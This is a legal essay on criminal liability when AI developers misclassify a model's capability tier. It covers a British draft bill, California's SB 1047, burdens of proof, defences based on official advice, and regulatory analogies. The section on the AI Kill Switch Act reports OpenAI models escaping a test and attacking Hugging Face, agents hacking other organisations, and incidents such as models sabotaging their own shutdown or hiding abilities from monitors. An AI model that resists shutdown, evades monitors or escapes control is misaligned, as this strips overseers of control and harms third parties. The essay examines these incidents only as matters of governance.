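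Some testing might be a crime under the draft. Clause 7 could apply to evaluators who train a model on hacking exercises to find its limits, and to a security company that trains one to test its clients' networks. The draft rules out the defence that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes. Anyone who runs a superintelligent system to find out what it can do is also operating it, which clause 9 forbids. ControlAI is very unlikely to have wanted to discourage evaluation, and an exception for it would be easy to write.

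Clause 23 of the draft requires the Home Secretary to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from reporting unintended results. The scheme must require proof that the person reporting took prescribed measures to avoid an offence. However, the Act would take effect three months after Royal Assent, while the Home Secretary would have six months to create the scheme. Until the scheme exists, a developer could discover that it might be committing a serious offence and have no assurance about what would happen if it reported this.

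A separate duty to test would deal with ignorance more directly. In Britain, a driver who refuses a police request for a breath specimen without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, so a drunk driver gains little by refusing. Similarly, a legislature could require developers above a compute threshold to run specified tests before release and keep the results. A developer knows whether it has run a test, even if it cannot be sure of its model's tier. The legislature could then reserve the most serious offence for developers who knew the tier, without giving developers a reason to avoid finding out.

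A duty to test must specify how to test, because a developer could otherwise comply by using a weak prompt and one attempt per task. Clause 13(4) of the British draft requires regulations on filtering training data, avoiding training that rewards the four precursor skills, and identifying other abilities that might transfer to them. It does not expressly require tests for those skills, though the Home Secretary might be able to add a testing duty as a further precaution.

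### An ability that testers find later

In the invented case, nobody changed the model between the scores of 17 and 26. The rule against retroactive punishment does not clearly help the developer, because the statute was in force at release and only the evidence is new. Police can likewise use a new DNA technique to solve an old murder, but the murderer knew what he had done. A requirement of knowledge or recklessness at the time of release would protect the developer. Under strict liability, the developer's liability would depend on how a court read "succeeds".

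The need for fair warning would limit how a court could read "succeeds." In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an unforeseeable reading of a statute can deny fair warning in the same way as a retroactive law. South Carolina's courts had stretched a trespass law, which forbade only entering after being warned not to, to convict two Black students who sat down in a segregated restaurant and refused to leave. The developer could argue that nobody would expect "succeeds" to include success by methods that did not yet exist.

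If we again assume that every success rate was equally likely at the start, the second score of 26 out of 40 means there is about a 97% chance that the model would solve at least half of the class under the new conditions. If those conditions count, a developer who keeps the model on sale after learning of this score will struggle to deny knowledge.

In English law, an act that begins innocently can become a crime if the person forms a guilty mind while it continues. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a constable's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The court treated this as one continuing act that became an assault once he knew the car was there. The daily offences in clause 10 of the British draft extend a similar idea. Clause 17 adds a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover, so a company with an annual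 turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to about £1.4 million a day.

The draft does not give a developer time to react after a discovery. A company that hosts its own model can switch it off within hours, although customers may depend on it. A company that has published its model's parameters can't recall the copies, and whether it is still "deploying" anything is debatable. It may still have to act. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and did nothing about it once he knew. Similarly, a developer that has published its parameters might at least have to warn the authorities and stop offering new downloads.

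### An ability that somebody adds later

Sometimes a model lacks the ability at release and gains it later through fine-tuning or a new tool. If the developer did the fine-tuning, it must classify the model again before releasing the update. If an outsider did it, the original release should normally remain lawful, although the American summary's wording about systems that "can easily be modified" or the British offence of recklessly helping to develop a superintelligent system could change that result.

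It will often take an experiment to tell whether an ability was added after release or was already present but hidden. Testers could run a saved copy of the released version with the tools and methods available on the release date. If it solves 26 tasks, the ability was already present at release. If it solves 17 and reaches 26 only when connected to a new database of software flaws, the database probably supplied what was missing. The comparison is less useful when extra training is involved, because the training may itself create the ability. A developer who does not keep the original version, the tools and the logs may be unable to show whether the ability was added or hidden.

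### A threshold that moves

If the legislature lowers the threshold for tier 2 from 50% of the tasks to 40%, a model that solves 42.5% moves into tier 2 even though the developer did nothing. The US Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights prevent a conviction for releasing the model before the change, but they do not necessarily protect a developer who continues to offer it afterward.

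In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a Georgia sheriff seized liquor that a man had bought lawfully before the state banned possession. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the ban was not retroactive because it applied to keeping the liquor after the law took effect. By the same reasoning, a state could require the developer to withdraw its model or add precautions from the date of the change. Fair notice would still call for a reasonable time to comply.

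European law sets a similar limit on continuing offences. *Rohlena v. Czech Republic* (2015) concerned a man who abused his wife between 2000 and 2006. In 2004, the Czech parliament created a specific offence of abusing someone in the same household, and the courts applied it to the whole period. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this because his earlier conduct was already criminal under other provisions. A developer's earlier release was not criminal, so a court could not use a rule like clause 10 to apply the offence to the months before the threshold changed.

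Legislators may also raise a threshold as they learn that models of a given size are safer than they feared. In *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009), the European Court held that if the law changes between the offence and the final judgment, courts must apply the version most lenient to the accused. Franco Scoppola had killed his wife in 1999. A law in force for part of 2000 would have limited his sentence to 30 years after a summary trial, but the Italian courts applied a later, harsher law and gave him life. A developer that released a model trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP without precautions could invoke the principle if the legislature raised the threshold to 10^27 before its trial.

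The developer might still lose if the court saw the new threshold as a response to changed circumstances. In *Paoletti* (2016), the defendants were accused of helping Romanians immigrate illegally before Romania joined the EU. Romanians could enter freely by the time of the trial, but the EU's Court of Justice allowed the prosecution because the offence itself had not changed. Prosecutors could similarly argue that a model was dangerous when the developer released it, and that the legislature raised the threshold only because society's defences had since improved.

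American federal law gives the developer less help. Under a general statute from 1871, repealing a law does not cancel penalties already incurred unless Congress expressly says so. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court took a similar approach to a rule set outside the statute. A company had allegedly sold machine guns to Bolivia during a presidential embargo, and the Court allowed the prosecution to continue even though the president had lifted the embargo before the indictment.

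## Who bears the risk of a misclassified model

The mental element of the offence partly determines who bears the risk when an honest developer puts a model in the wrong tier. A knowledge requirement spares some developers whom strict liability would convict. The allocation of risk also depends on who must prove the tier, what defences exist and whose advice a developer may rely on.

### Who pays for each error

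A false negative exposes the public to harm, and the developer can be prosecuted even if nobody is hurt. A false positive costs the developer money and also harms users, such as a hospital that wanted to use the model to find flaws in its own network.

Criminal courts see only false negatives, in which a developer treated a dangerous model as harmless. Nobody prosecutes a developer for withholding a harmless model, so if the penalties are severe, cautious companies will hold back too many models, and this won't come to light at trial. Officials can also restrict a harmless model by mistake. Under the British draft, an emergency direction can last six months, and the minister can renew it. The draft provides no appeal and no compensation if the model turns out to be harmless, although the developer could ask the High Court to review the decision.

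Who should bear the risk also depends on who ran the test. A developer that tests its own model chooses the tasks and tools, decides when to stop, and usually hopes for a low score, so it has a weak excuse if the score was too low. An outside evaluator may be more sceptical, but it often has less time and access. If a government institute wrongly put the model in tier 1, a prosecution would mean that one part of the state was punishing the developer for relying on another part's classification.

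### The burden of proof

In an ordinary criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every fact that makes up the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970). If the model's tier is one of those facts, jurors must acquit when they cannot tell which side of the threshold the model was on. The public then bears the risk, because some acquitted developers will have released a tier 2 model.

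A legislature can shift that risk to the developer with a reverse burden. It could make it a crime to release, without precautions, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer proves that the model is in tier 1. American courts allow reverse burdens within limits. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), a man who had shot his estranged wife's companion had to prove "extreme emotional disturbance" to reduce murder to manslaughter. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because the prosecution still had to prove every element of murder, but it warned that legislatures could not turn elements into defences without limit.

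The European Court of Human Rights set its test for presumptions against the accused in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). Salabiaku went to a Paris airport expecting a parcel of food from Zaire and left with a locked trunk containing 10 kg of hidden cannabis. French customs law presumed that anyone possessing smuggled goods was guilty of smuggling. The court accepted this, but said states must keep such presumptions within reasonable limits, considering what is at stake for the accused, and must preserve the rights of the defence. It noted that the French courts had not applied the presumption automatically. An airline employee had warned Salabiaku to leave the trunk unless he was sure it was his.

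In *Sheldrake v. DPP* (2004), the House of Lords decided two appeals together, with different results. Police had found Peter Sheldrake drunk in his parked car, and the law gave him a defence if he proved that he was unlikely to drive. The judges thought this fair because he knew his own plans better than anyone. The other appeal concerned membership of a banned terrorist group, which carried a maximum sentence of ten years. The accused had a defence if he had joined before the ban and had taken no part in the group's activities since the ban. The judges held by three votes to two that he needed only to raise some evidence of this, and the prosecution then had to disprove it. The majority feared that blameless people might be unable to prove their innocence.

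A developer is in a similar position to Sheldrake when the dispute is about its chip-hours or test records, because it holds that evidence. It is more like the man accused of belonging to a proscribed organisation when the dispute is about an ability that nobody has yet got the model to show. A long prison sentence would also count against a full reverse burden.

The 17% risk that made recklessness arguable also means an 83% chance that the invented developer's model would solve less than half of the class under the same conditions. That would satisfy a court that asks only what is more likely than not. A developer that had run no tests would have no such evidence to offer, so a reverse burden encourages testing. But if results from better elicitation count under the statute, the later score of 26 would probably defeat the defence.

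ControlAI wrote two presumptions into clause 8, but only the one about prescribed precautions is expressly subject to "evidence to the contrary". A prosecutor could therefore argue that the accused may not rebut the presumption about material improvements. A court that followed *Salabiaku* would probably let the accused try to rebut it.

### Proof of reasonable care

Canadian law offers a compromise in which the accused proves its own carefulness instead of the disputed fact. The city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish. The company covered some springs with waste and polluted a nearby creek, and prosecutors charged the city as well. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), Justice Dickson sorted offences into three classes:

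| Class | What the prosecution must prove | What can excuse the accused |
|---|---|---|
| True crimes | The act and a guilty mind | Any reasonable doubt about either |
| Public welfare offences, such as pollution | The act | Proof, on the balance of probabilities, of reasonable care or a reasonable mistake of fact |
| Absolute liability, where the legislature has made this clear | The act | Lack of fault is no excuse |

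Confusingly, Dickson called the middle class "strict liability", although lawyers elsewhere often use that term for offences without a defence of reasonable care.

A release offence punishable by a fine might fit the middle class of offence. The prosecution would still have to prove that the model was in tier 2, and the developer could then defend itself by showing that it had tested carefully. Its records would be direct evidence of that care, though they can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld this reverse burden for false advertising, which carried up to five years in prison. An offence with a life sentence looks much more like a true crime.

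Hiring an expert evaluator would not by itself prove that a developer took care. Dickson wrote that a city cannot escape responsibility by contracting out its rubbish disposal, because it can control and supervise the people it hires. A developer likewise chooses how much time, access and information its evaluator gets. Waiting to hear from the authorities is not enough either. In *Lévis (City) v. Tétreault* (2006), a man drove on an expired licence and said he had expected a renewal notice. The court convicted him because he had done nothing to find out what the law required.

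### Relying on official advice

Sometimes the government causes the mistake. The Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation discharged waste into a river without the permit that an 1899 law required. For decades, the Army Corps of Engineers, which issued the permits, had read the law to cover only waste that obstructed shipping. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company must have a chance to show that the Corps had misled it, because convicting a company misled in this way would deny it fair warning.

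Canada has a more detailed defence, called officially induced error, which the accused must prove. The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed its six conditions in *Lévis (City) v. Tétreault* (2006). The table applies them to a developer that asked a government institute whether its model was in tier 2 and was wrongly told that it was not.

| Condition | The developer's position |
|---|---|
| The mistake was about law, or about law and fact together | Probably met if the institute named the tier, but not if it only reported a wrong score |
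| The accused had thought about the legal consequences | Met, since it asked about the tier |
| The advice came from an appropriate official | Depends on whether the institute's job includes classifying models |
| The advice was reasonable | Doubtful if the institute had tried only a few simple prompts |
| The advice was wrong | Met |
| The accused relied on it | Not met if the company would have released the model anyway |

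A mistake about the score alone would instead fall under the defence of reasonable care, but in Canada that defence does not excuse a pure mistake of law, however diligently the accused tried to understand the rules.

In the same judgment, the court rejected a company's claim that officials had misled it. A licensing office had promised to send a renewal notice for the company's vehicle registration but left the apartment number off the address, so the notice never arrived. The company had not asked about its legal duty to pay, so it had no advice to rely on. The court later stressed that judges assess the advice objectively. In a short ruling, the Supreme Court of Canada (2017) refused the defence because the advice was not reasonable and had not come from an appropriate official.

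The defence sometimes succeeds. A construction firm defeated a charge of driving a snowplough without a permit because staff at a ministry counter had told it the vehicle was exempt, according to Mondaq's *Misled By Official, Company Proves "Officially Induced Error", Beats Charges* (2015). OHS Insider recounts that a fisherman also won after he exceeded his licence's limit for snow crab. An official had told him the department would not enforce the limit, as had been its practice for several years. New managers then enforced it, and an AI institute could change its practice just as suddenly.

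Silence from a regulator does not count as advice. In *La Souveraine* (2013), an insurer explained to Quebec's financial regulator why it thought a rule did not apply to its business. The insurer heard nothing until the regulator charged it, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld its convictions. A developer that sends its test results to an institute and gets no reply should not treat the silence as clearance.

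English law has no general defence of relying on official advice, but a judge can stop a prosecution as an abuse of process. This happened in *Postermobile v. Brent* (1997), after council officers had told a company that it did not need permission for its advertising hoardings. Under the British AI draft, inspectors could test a model and find nothing, but the draft attaches no legal protection to that result.

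### Relying on a private evaluator

A private evaluator cannot grant permission on behalf of the state, so its mistake would not normally support a defence of official error. In the closest American case, *United States v. Tallmadge* (1987), a federally licensed gun dealer had assured a man with a reduced felony conviction that he could lawfully buy a gun. A federal appeals court overturned the man's firearms conviction because it regarded the dealer as the government's agent for this purpose. Other appeals courts have refused to follow the decision because a licence to sell guns does not authorise a dealer to speak for the government.

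A developer could make the same argument about the licensed bodies that would assess the largest developers under Obernolte's bill. If a statute gave such a body the power to decide a model's tier, the developer could fairly say that the state had told it whom to trust. The argument would be weaker if the licence showed only that the evaluator was competent.

A private report is still evidence of reasonable care, and it supports a claim that the developer did not know the model's tier, provided the evaluator had an accurate account of the model. How much the report helps depends largely on what it concludes. Anthropic, for example, could not have used METR's review of its July models to show that they were below the early-warning threshold.

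A contract can make the evaluator pay for a careless test, though evaluators usually limit the amount. It cannot transfer a prison sentence.

### The British defence for individuals

Under clause 22 of the British draft, anyone who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it. This could cover a junior engineer on a company's project, and might even cover an outside tester whose mistaken report led the company to release a superintelligent system.

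ControlAI balances this with a defence, but only for individuals. The accused must show all three of the following:

1. They had no intention of taking part in activities that "would or might" amount to an offence or contribute to one.
2. They could not reasonably have known that they were doing so.
3. They took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

The word "might" makes this hard to satisfy. If the British draft covered the invented offence and prosecutors charged the developer's chief scientist, the scientist would probably fail the second condition, because a score three tasks below the threshold is a clear sign that the release might be criminal. The third condition would also be a problem, because more testing was an obvious further step. If the model had instead scored only 5 out of 40 after thorough elicitation, the scientist would have a good defence.

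The first condition is also unclear. Staff at a security company who train a model in hacking to protect clients intend to do that training. They fail the condition if it excludes anyone who intended the activity, but they may meet it if it excludes only people who intended something they knew might be criminal.

The defence adds little to a charge of recklessness, because a developer that acted as a reasonable person would was not reckless. It matters more to employees whom clause 22 makes responsible for the company's crime, because the draft does not separately require proof that they knew of it. An English court would have to decide whether "show" means proving all three conditions or only raising evidence of them. *Sheldrake* favours the lighter burden, because the possible sentence is life and blameless employees are at risk of conviction.

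A company has no equivalent defence, even if every person who worked on the model has one. It could plead a "reasonable excuse" for failing to take prescribed precautions, but the offences of developing and deploying superintelligence have no such exception. Companies are better protected under the failure-to-prevent offences for bribery and fraud, which include a procedures defence.

### Reporting one's own mistake

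The self-reporting scheme in clause 23 should encourage a developer to report when a later test gives a higher score, but the clause leaves the developer's protection to regulations and does not itself grant immunity. It also does not prevent prosecutors from using the report as evidence. Clause 37 expressly allows them to use information that officials obtain under that part of the draft, so the regulations would have to restrict this use.

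The regulations must also reduce the liability of people who help the authorities catch someone else, if they do so before an investigation into themselves begins. A developer can therefore be more certain of leniency for reporting a rival than for reporting its own accident.

Clause 24 expressly gives whistle-blowers immunity, but only from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4. The offences of developing and deploying superintelligence are in Part 2. On a literal reading, an engineer who reported such an offence could be immune from a charge of obstructing an inspector and still face life imprisonment for their part in the offence they reported. ControlAI presumably intended the immunity to be broader.

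### California's certificates

The California Legislature considered dividing the risk differently. The 8 April version of its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to classify their own models before training. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, after allowing for a margin of safety. Hazardous capabilities included helping to create weapons of mass destruction and causing $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model with this determination would have been exempt from most of the bill's duties.

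The developer had to certify the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California means knowingly stating something false as true, so an honest mistake about the model would not have been a crime. Other breaches carried civil penalties, starting at up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour.

The bill also treated developers who made a good-faith error as having complied if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they had met the remaining duties. The hypothetical developer, whose model received its higher score six months after release, would have been too late because the 30 days ran from the end of training, not from the discovery of the error.

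A developer whose model scored 17 against a threshold of 20 would probably have had no valid determination. Such a model seems to be one that "may come close", and the bill counted abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate them. The developer therefore bore most of the risk of weak elicitation. A determination gave it no protection if it was unreasonable, as it was if it ignored a foreseeable weakness in the tests. A weakness was foreseeable if any developer of a comparable model had already identified it, apparently even if that developer had kept the finding secret.

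By 5 June, the California Legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. Developers now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability, which the bill said did not mean full or practical certainty. The Legislature kept the perjury rule and extended it to the yearly compliance certificates. It also kept the protection for good-faith errors.

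Legislators later removed the exemption and the good-faith rule attached to it. In August, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the penalties for perjury with civil ones, and Governor Newsom vetoed the final bill in September. SB 53 contains a similar but narrower good-faith protection. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

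### A margin of error for hemp

American hemp farmers already work under a law that uses a measurement to separate their crop from an illegal drug. Hemp and marijuana are the same species, but cannabis is legally hemp if THC, its main intoxicating chemical, makes up no more than 0.3% of its dry weight, and marijuana if it makes up more.

eCFR's *Domestic Hemp Production Program* (2021) requires laboratories to report the uncertainty of their THC measurements. A crop passes if the resulting range includes 0.3% or less. For example, a result of 0.35% with an uncertainty of ±0.06% gives a range of 0.29% to 0.41%, so the crop passes. But this tolerance applies only to the farming programme and expressly leaves the criminal definition of marijuana unchanged, so a crop that passes can still be marijuana in law.

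Other rules protect the farmer. A farmer who made reasonable efforts to grow hemp does not commit even a negligent violation unless the crop exceeds 1.0% THC. A negligent violation leads to a correction plan, and three within five years lead to a five-year ban on growing hemp, but neither leads to criminal enforcement. Officials must report a farmer to the US Attorney General if they find that the violation was reckless or intentional. Whether or not the farmer was at fault, they must dispose of a crop that fails the test unless they can process it into something that passes. The farmer therefore bears the financial risk of a bad result, but faces prosecution only for serious fault.

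A similar tolerance would greatly help the invented developer, because the 95% intervals for both scores, 17 and 26 out of 40, include results below half. The model would fail a 40-task test only if it scored 27 or more, which in effect raises the threshold from 50% to 67.5%. On a 10-task test, it could score 8 and still pass, because a smaller test has a wider margin of error. A legislature that copied the hemp rule would need to set a minimum number of tasks, because otherwise developers would benefit from using less precise tests.

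The early version of SB 1047 resolved doubt in the public's favor by requiring a margin of safety. If that margin required the whole interval to be below half, a developer would need a score of 13 or less out of 40. Scores from 14 to 26 leave the tier in doubt, so the legislature's choice of rule determines whether the developer or the public bears the risk of misclassification.

The hemp tolerance covers uncertainty in the laboratory's measurement but not in the choice of which plants to test. In its comment on the 2019 interim rule, the trade group Vote Hemp argued that regulators should also account for sampling uncertainty. An AI test has the same gap if its stated margin of error covers scoring mistakes but not the choice of tasks.

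Congress recently changed the legal definition of hemp. *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect* (Angell, 2026) reports that hemp products with certain synthetic ingredients have been illegal under federal law since 12 November 2026. From 11 December, the 0.3% limit is due to cover total THC, including an acid that turns into THC when heated, according to *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The farming rules already count that acid. On 1 December, growers were still asking Congress to stop the change, according to *Hemp Farmers Plead With Congress To Delay THC Product Ban* (Angell, 2026).

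The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* explains that products outside the new definition become marijuana or controlled THC. Whether a product falls outside it can depend on which chemicals the cannabis plant can make naturally. Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to list these chemicals within 90 days of November 2025, but the agency had published no list by late September 2026. Until it publishes one, sellers have to work out the chemistry themselves, and a mistake could mean dealing in a controlled substance.

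### Hazardous waste

Under US federal rules, a business that produces waste must determine accurately whether it is hazardous, at the point where the waste first arises and before anyone dilutes it. The business may rely on what it knows of its materials and processes, but it must test the waste if that knowledge is not enough for an accurate answer. All but the smallest producers must keep records of how they reached their conclusion.

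The test for toxic waste avoids much of the argument about elicitation because regulators have specified the procedure. A laboratory shakes a sample in a mildly acidic liquid for about 18 hours to imitate conditions in a landfill, then measures what has dissolved. Waste is hazardous if, for example, the liquid contains at least 5 milligrams of lead per litre. A harsher acid might extract more lead, but that would not change the waste's legal class. Some dangerous waste may pass because real landfills differ from the test.

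A company that misclassifies its waste can face civil penalties even if it was careful. Storing or disposing of hazardous waste without a permit is a crime only if done knowingly, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. Most appeals courts do not require proof that the accused knew the regulations classed the waste as hazardous. In *United States v. Baytank* (1991), the court thought it enough that the accused knew what they were storing and that it could harm people or the environment. Misunderstanding the rules therefore gives little protection, but an honest mistake about what the material is can be a defence.

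This system would be harder for AI developers. A factory usually knows which chemicals it used, but a developer that knows its training data and methods in detail may still not know what the model can do. AI researchers also have no agreed procedure that specifies how to elicit a model's capabilities, as the landfill test specifies the acid and the 18 hours.

### The invented case under five rules

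The table applies five rules to the developer whose model scored 17 out of 40, and which tested no further and released the model without precautions. The assumptions are that training compute was below the threshold and that repeated tests confirm the later result, so jurors are sure that the model can solve more than half of the tasks with better elicitation. The charge covers only the original release, not sales after the discovery. "Official clearance" means that the law authorised an institute to decide the tier, and that the institute, with full information, put the model in tier 1 before release.

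| Rule | If only the original test conditions count | If later elicitation counts | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, with the prosecution proving the tier | Not guilty, because the tier is in doubt | Guilty | The developer, for hidden abilities; the public, for doubtful scores |
| Reverse burden on the tier | Probably not guilty, because tier 1 is more likely than not | Guilty | The developer |
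| Negligence | Not guilty, because the tier is in doubt | Probably guilty, unless more testing at the time would also have given a low score | The developer if careless, otherwise the public |
| Knowledge | Not guilty | Not guilty | The public |
| Official clearance | Not guilty | Not guilty | The public, for the institute's mistakes |

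## Ways of drafting the offence to give clearer notice

In the invented case, releasing the model both triggers the duty and breaches it, and prosecutors can bring a charge without anyone first telling the developer which tier its model is in. A legislature can avoid this by having the tier decided outside the criminal trial. The offence can then be something the developer knows it is doing, such as disobeying an order or falsifying a score.

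### Orders addressed to one developer

Legislators can limit the offence to what a developer does after officials notify it that its model is dangerous. A jury would then have to decide whether the developer received the notice and ignored it, which is much easier than deciding what a model can do.

The EU and the British draft use this method, as does the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican.

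| Scheme | What officials must conclude | Limits on the order | Maximum penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation | The model presents systemic risk | The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months | A fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| British suspension notice (clause 26) | The person has broken the law, or probably will, and the activity could contribute to superintelligence | It must state its grounds, but can last for any specified period | Two years in prison |
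| British emergency direction (clause 29) | A dangerous skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens national security | It must state its grounds and evidence, and lasts up to six months at a time | Two years in prison |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | It must be proportionate, and the company has 60 days to go to court | A civil penalty of $20 million a day |

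In the EU, designation matters most for models below the compute threshold. The European Commission can consider capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a request for reassessment must rely on reasons that have arisen since the designation. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong to designate its model in the first place would have to go to the EU's courts instead.

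The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the upper tier, subject to trade secret protection. A company like Airbnb could then look up the tier of a base model whose training compute it does not know.

Fair notice also requires time to comply, which Article 52 does not provide. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, works better in this respect. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT under that law on 31 August 2026 and gave it until the end of November to comply.

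The two British orders overlap. ControlAI requires the minister to explain each renewal of an emergency direction to Parliament, but sets no such requirement or maximum length for a suspension notice. A minister who believed a developer was likely to break the law could therefore choose the order with fewer checks.

A developer that thinks a British order is mistaken would be wise to challenge it in the High Court before disobeying it. In *R v Wicks* (1997), a man was prosecuted for ignoring a planning notice, and the House of Lords held that he could not argue at his trial that the council had issued it in bad faith. An English court might treat an emergency direction the same way, unless the developer's objection amounted to a "reasonable excuse".

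### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require covered companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reproduces a news report that describes a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because it allows an order only after an incident.

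Covered incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding an ability from a monitoring system, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage in a way that nobody intended. They also include any case of a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. This last category is very broad, but a company does not break the law merely by having such an incident. It must report the incident within 15 days and obey any order that follows.

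The bill creates no crimes. A company that ignores an order faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations carry up to $2 million a day. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The Secretary must explain the order to Congress, but the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to explain it to the company.

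It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested when they escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which suggests that red-teaming ends when a model escapes, but the bill does not define "structured testing". It is also uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from a test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked other organisations.

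Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has already used an order backed by criminal penalties against an AI developer. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on its recipient. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Wilfully violating US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison.

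Anthropic disabled both models for all customers on the day of the order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the order cut off Americans too.

Anthropic knew what it had to do, but Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos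 5* (2026).

An order also gives notice only to the company that receives it. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), written during the suspension, pointed out that action against a single model raised questions for the whole industry. A rival with an equally capable model could not tell whether it would receive the next order. Published reasons would have helped that rival, just as the British draft's requirement to state evidence would help the developer that receives a direction.

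### Orders that come too late

The main objection to relying on orders is that the harm may occur before an order is made. Lutnick's letter arrived after Anthropic had released the models. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials have to wait for an incident, and if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the first incident could be catastrophic. ControlAI's clause 29 is better in this respect because the minister can act while a skill is still "approaching" a dangerous level. But the minister has to know about the model, and an order cannot recall parameters that a developer has already published.

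A developer could also try to evade an order by releasing a slightly altered model under a new name or moving the work to a related company. Officials can prevent some of this by naming activities as well as models, as the British draft allows. Moving the work abroad might succeed, since the draft's offences do not cover activities wholly outside the UK, though they do cover a person abroad who directs work in the UK.

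### Official rulings before release

If the government may be slow to act, the law can let developers request a classification themselves. A developer would send its model and test records to an official institute, which would decide the model's tier. While that decision stood, nobody could prosecute the developer for treating the model as belonging to that tier. Unlike the defences for relying on official advice, this protection would be written into the statute, so the developer would know about it in advance.

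The US Department of Justice already gives rulings of this kind on foreign bribery. A company can describe a planned transaction and ask whether prosecutors would consider it legal, and the department must answer within 30 days of receiving all the information it needs. A favourable answer creates a presumption that the transaction is lawful, which prosecutors can try to rebut. Companies have asked for fewer than a hundred of these opinions since 1980, perhaps because a request draws prosecutors' attention to a doubtful deal. AI developers might hesitate for the same reason, especially if they could release a model without asking.

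Speed is a greater difficulty for AI. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that administrative procedure may be too slow for a fast-moving technology. A deadline for officials would help, as it does in American merger control. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the companies may go ahead, although the government can still sue later. An AI statute could give developers stronger protection by treating the regulator's silence as a ruling that the model is in the lower tier, but an overworked institute would then clear dangerous models by default.

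A developer could obtain a favourable ruling by submitting a weakened model or leaving out its worst results. The statute should therefore withdraw the ruling's protection if the developer hid anything important. It should also specify how much a model can change before the developer needs a new ruling.

Officials may also change their minds. For years, the US firearms bureau told makers of bump stocks, devices that help a rifle fire rapidly, that their products were not machine guns. In 2018 it decided that they were, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that they were not machine guns. A developer with a ruling would need similar protection for its past conduct and time to comply with a new decision. Mark and Scher argue that regulators running approval schemes should define what a developer is entitled to and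 when the entitlement begins.

### A margin between civil and criminal liability

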